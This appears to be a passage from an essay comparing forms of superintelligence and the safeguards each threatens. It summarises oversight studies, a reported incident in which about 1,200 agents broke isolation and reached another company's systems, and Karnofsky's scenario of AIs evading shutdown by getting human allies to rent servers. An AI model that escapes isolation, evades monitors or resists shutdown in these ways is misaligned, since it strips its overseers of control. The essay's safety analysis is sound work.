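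So the number of agents did weaken isolation in this case, but it isn't clear how much of the failure it caused. OpenAI acknowledges that it concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Better coverage might have exposed the first few messages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports the company's later conclusion that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. That conclusion is about capability, and a single highly capable agent might have broken its isolation too.

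The group was also less formidable than its size suggests. Wijk and colleagues describe coordination failures and open conflicts between agents. They estimate that one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The attack had died down considerably by July 12, after many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. A lack of useful results also contributed. If large groups of agents usually depend on a few organisers, a company could do a lot of good by finding and stopping those first.

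### Quality and expert judgement

A reviewer with plenty of time and a complete record can still fail to understand what a system is doing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, predicted AI systems whose behaviour people "couldn't even begin to understand". But in the same essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* from Situational Awareness, he imagined billions of such systems, so the essay doesn't separate the danger of their intelligence from the danger of their number.

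Researchers have begun to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which one model's role was to deceive and another's was to detect the deception, then rated them roughly as chess players are rated. They then estimated how well oversight would work against a system rated 400 points above its overseer. In chess, a player with that lead would be expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. The estimates allowed for a chain of overseers, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. The estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in computer code.

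These figures support the worry about quality, though they come from games and may not hold elsewhere. They also show that the success rate depends heavily on the kind of task. A company that knew only that its model was "400 points stronger" would not know whether to expect success half the time or a tenth of the time.

People can also misjudge a system that has not improved. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval and then asked people to check the answers under a time limit. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. Reviewers accepted incorrect answers about 24 percentage points more often on a reading test and 18 points more often on programming problems. Reviewers' failure to catch a system's errors is therefore weak evidence that the system has a superior mind.

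In other experiments, help from a second AI improved human judgement. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories they had not read. When two models argued for opposite answers and quoted the text, people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But these judges lacked information rather than intelligence. They could understand the relevant passage once they saw it, whereas people might not understand the argument for a new kind of reactor even after reading it.

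People can check some results without understanding them. When OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a proof checker confirmed every step before any specialist had understood the argument. This kind of review works however far the quality of a system's thinking exceeds ours. But nobody can state "this drug is safe" or "this company strategy won't give the AI more power" precisely enough for a proof checker. A cautious developer could still use its cleverest systems mainly for problems with checkable answers, as Bostrom suggested for oracles, and accept slower progress elsewhere.

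### Several hundred million ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky thinks the debate about superhuman minds distracts from a simpler danger. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as people, but that a great many of them work together against humanity.

His numbers come from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, he supposes that someone builds the first human-level AI in about 2036. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, so their number could reach billions.

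People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects them to find computers that the AIs' owners can't reach, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them. Applied to Control Room, his answer means that a halt system protects a company only while the company controls the hardware. His point is fair, but the AIs would have to secure those servers before anyone noticed, and they would be easiest to stop early on.

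The risk also depends heavily on whether AIs would want to overthrow anyone. Karnofsky deliberately sets that question aside and asks only whether they could. Several hundred million systems that pursue different goals, or that mostly do as their users ask, would be more like a workforce than an army. The attack on Hugging Face makes some coordination between agents more believable, but those agents were trying to get better scores on a test.

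Karnofsky writes that the danger doesn't rely on "superintelligence", by which he means abilities vastly beyond those of humans. Bostrom, however, would probably call several hundred million skilled minds that cooperate well a collective superintelligence, since no existing organisation could match them. They define the word differently but agree that numbers alone might be enough for a catastrophe, without *quality* superintelligence. Knowing the type is still just as useful to a safety team, because if the danger comes from numbers, isolation and independent monitors would be the safeguards to strengthen.

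Speed could substitute for much of that population. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 300 million people, if the work can be divided well among them. Number and speed are interchangeable in determining the total labour available to a hostile AI, so the equation for $W$ multiplies them.

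### Danger defined without a type

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the dangerous systems by what they can do. He concentrates on systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model represents reasonably accurately what they could gain by acquiring and keeping power over people.

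A machine could meet the capability condition through speed, better ideas or being one of a large group, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on which. It also doesn't have to be superhuman in virtually all domains. A system that was brilliant at persuasion but mediocre at poetry and chemistry could qualify. A program that translates a million pages a second but has no plans of its own would not qualify.

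Planning and strategic awareness depend more on how developers train and use a system than on which of Bostrom's forms it takes. They are close to the properties that separate agents from systems that only predict. Carlsmith's list is clearly better than Bostrom's for an inspector who must decide whether a system is dangerous at all. If a model designs excellent proteins a thousand times faster than a laboratory, labeling it a "speed superintelligence" would be misleading. The inspector would learn more by asking whether the model plans, and whether its plans account for the people who could switch it off.

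The inspector can't tell from his criteria what to do next. One system might meet them because it is very fast, and another because it has ideas nobody can follow. An automatic cut-off would be a sensible precaution against the fast one but might do little about the other. So even when a system's form doesn't affect whether it is dangerous, it can affect how to respond.

### Power and permission

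The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and doubt that intelligence is the right thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. Humans today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, what an AI can do to the world depends heavily on what people connect it to, and organisations are slow to hand over control where mistakes have serious consequences. Genewein and colleagues describe a "normal technology" outcome in which AI's effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

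A mediocre program that controls a power station can do more harm than a brilliant one that only marks essays, so a regulator should look first at what a program is allowed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar engineering measures such as audits, monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic circuit breakers. They don't think these stop working at some threshold called superintelligence.

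The Hugging Face attack counts partly against them. The agents communicated and reached another company's systems, although nobody had permitted either. An AI may therefore have more power than people grant it, depending on how good it is at finding more. In their favour, OpenAI responded with the kind of measures they recommend, by pausing work, tightening access and extending its monitoring. The incident was also a serious crime rather than a catastrophe.

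The dispute about the word "intelligence" reflects a disagreement about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. If they hold, a quality superintelligence would have little advantage at the tasks that matter most for gaining power over people, and we would learn little about the risk from its type. If a model began to beat the best teams of forecasters by a wide margin, the case for treating quality as a separate danger would be much stronger.

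### How long the forms stay apart

Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others is another reason to think the type might not matter for long. Once a speed superintelligence had built a system with insights that it lacked itself, people would face both.

If he is right, a safety team can concentrate on the safeguard most at risk only until the first system builds a different one. The length of that period decides how much the type is worth knowing. Extending the equation for divisible work gives a rough estimate:

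$$T_{\text{build}} = \frac{N}{n\,v} + E$$

Here $N$ is the amount of thinking the new system requires, and $E$ is the time taken by everything that thinking can't shorten, such as training runs, experiments and chip deliveries.

Suppose that the design needs 1,000 person-years of thought and that training and testing take six months. A thousand minds at human speed would need a year for the thinking and 18 months in all. Ten thousand such minds, or one mind 10,000 times as fast, would do the thinking in about five weeks and finish in a little over seven months. Beyond that point, no increase in speed or number could save more than another five weeks. (If much of the design work is serial, the large group would take longer and the fast mind would not.)

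So once a system is powerful enough, the period lasts about as long as $E$, whichever form came first. Governments can act on this, since they can control access to large numbers of chips more easily than they can control how quickly a machine thinks. But $E$ could shrink, because a superintelligence with better ideas might find a training method that takes a week. In this respect, quality superintelligence would be the most dangerous form to have first.

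The claim about indirect reach also doesn't address whether the first system would be able or willing to build a successor. A confined system would have no laboratory to build one in. A system with its own goals might also hesitate, because a successor with different goals would be as much of a problem for it as for us. Bostrom's claim is plausible if it is about what each form could do with enough time and resources, but it doesn't mean the forms are equally dangerous at the start.

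There may never be a time when only one form exists. Amodei's forecast combines millions of copies with high speed. During 2026, sixty-four agents translated the Bun program through sheer numbers, while other models produced proofs that probably depended more on new ideas. A developer that waits to see which form arrives first could easily get all of them in the same product. Dropping one safeguard because the current model seems to threaten a different one would therefore be a mistake.

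### Who controls an intelligence explosion

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought classify routes to superintelligence rather than the finished systems. The types differ in which parts of AI development the AIs themselves can speed up.

In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve algorithms and training methods, and the improved AIs do the same, all on existing chips. If they can also design better chips, the result is an "AI-technology" explosion. A "full-stack" explosion adds chip production, with AIs and robots building the factories and the equipment inside them.

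The routes give power to different people. A company with enough chips and the best models could start a software explosion almost by itself, and outsiders might not notice. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that such an explosion could be over within months, in a world that otherwise looked much like today's. Making better chips requires the cooperation of specialised manufacturers, such as those in Taiwan and the Netherlands, each of which could demand something in return. Building factories on a huge scale takes land, energy, materials and an industrial workforce, so countries with large industries would be in a much stronger position. This route would also take longer and be hard to hide.

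Hardware alone already grows quickly. 80,000 Hours calculates that if chip production keeps doubling every year, a world that could run 270 million AIs in one year could run about 540 million the next. But a parliament has time to pass a law during a doubling that takes a year, and it might not during a software explosion that takes a few months.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions are not designed to make decisions that quickly, and that some of the challenges would arrive before there was an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably does what people want) to help with them. One such challenge is reaching agreements to share power. A company with an overwhelming lead has little reason to sign one, so its rivals and its government would need to negotiate it before the company gained that lead.

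These types pass the decision test better than Bostrom's forms. Someone worried that a single firm could seize control should watch for a software explosion, press for outside inspection of the leading laboratories and not rely on chipmakers' leverage over the firm. The same advice would apply whether the resulting system was fast, made up of many minds or brilliant, because any of the routes could produce the same machine.

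The predictions about power are less certain than the types. A software explosion could stall if researchers' experiments need more computing power than the company has. A government could take over the company during the explosion, and manufacturers could lose their leverage if AIs found substitutes for their products. Falling costs might also spread the technology. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would reduce the cost of a $1 billion workload to about $250,000 in six years. But the first company to run it would by then have had a six-year start.

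### Matching safeguards to types

A team that expected mainly speed would automate its decisions to pause, and might slow its models down deliberately. Against large numbers of agents, it would record every channel between them and use monitors from a different family of models. If it expected quality, it would favour work with checkable answers. The evidence for these matches is uneven:

| Type | Safeguard most at risk | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
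|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Human review before harm occurs | OpenAI allows up to an hour for an alert and a decision, and OpenAI up to 35 seconds for the halt | No clear case of speed alone defeating reviewers, and automated monitors can keep pace |
| Collective | Isolation of agents from one another | Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated and achieved things that one agent probably could not | Monitoring had gaps, and a single capable agent might also have escaped |
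| Quality | Expert judgement of the results | Engels and colleagues estimated about 10% success at finding hidden flaws in a much stronger model's code | Success was about 52% in debate, and proof checkers work without human understanding |
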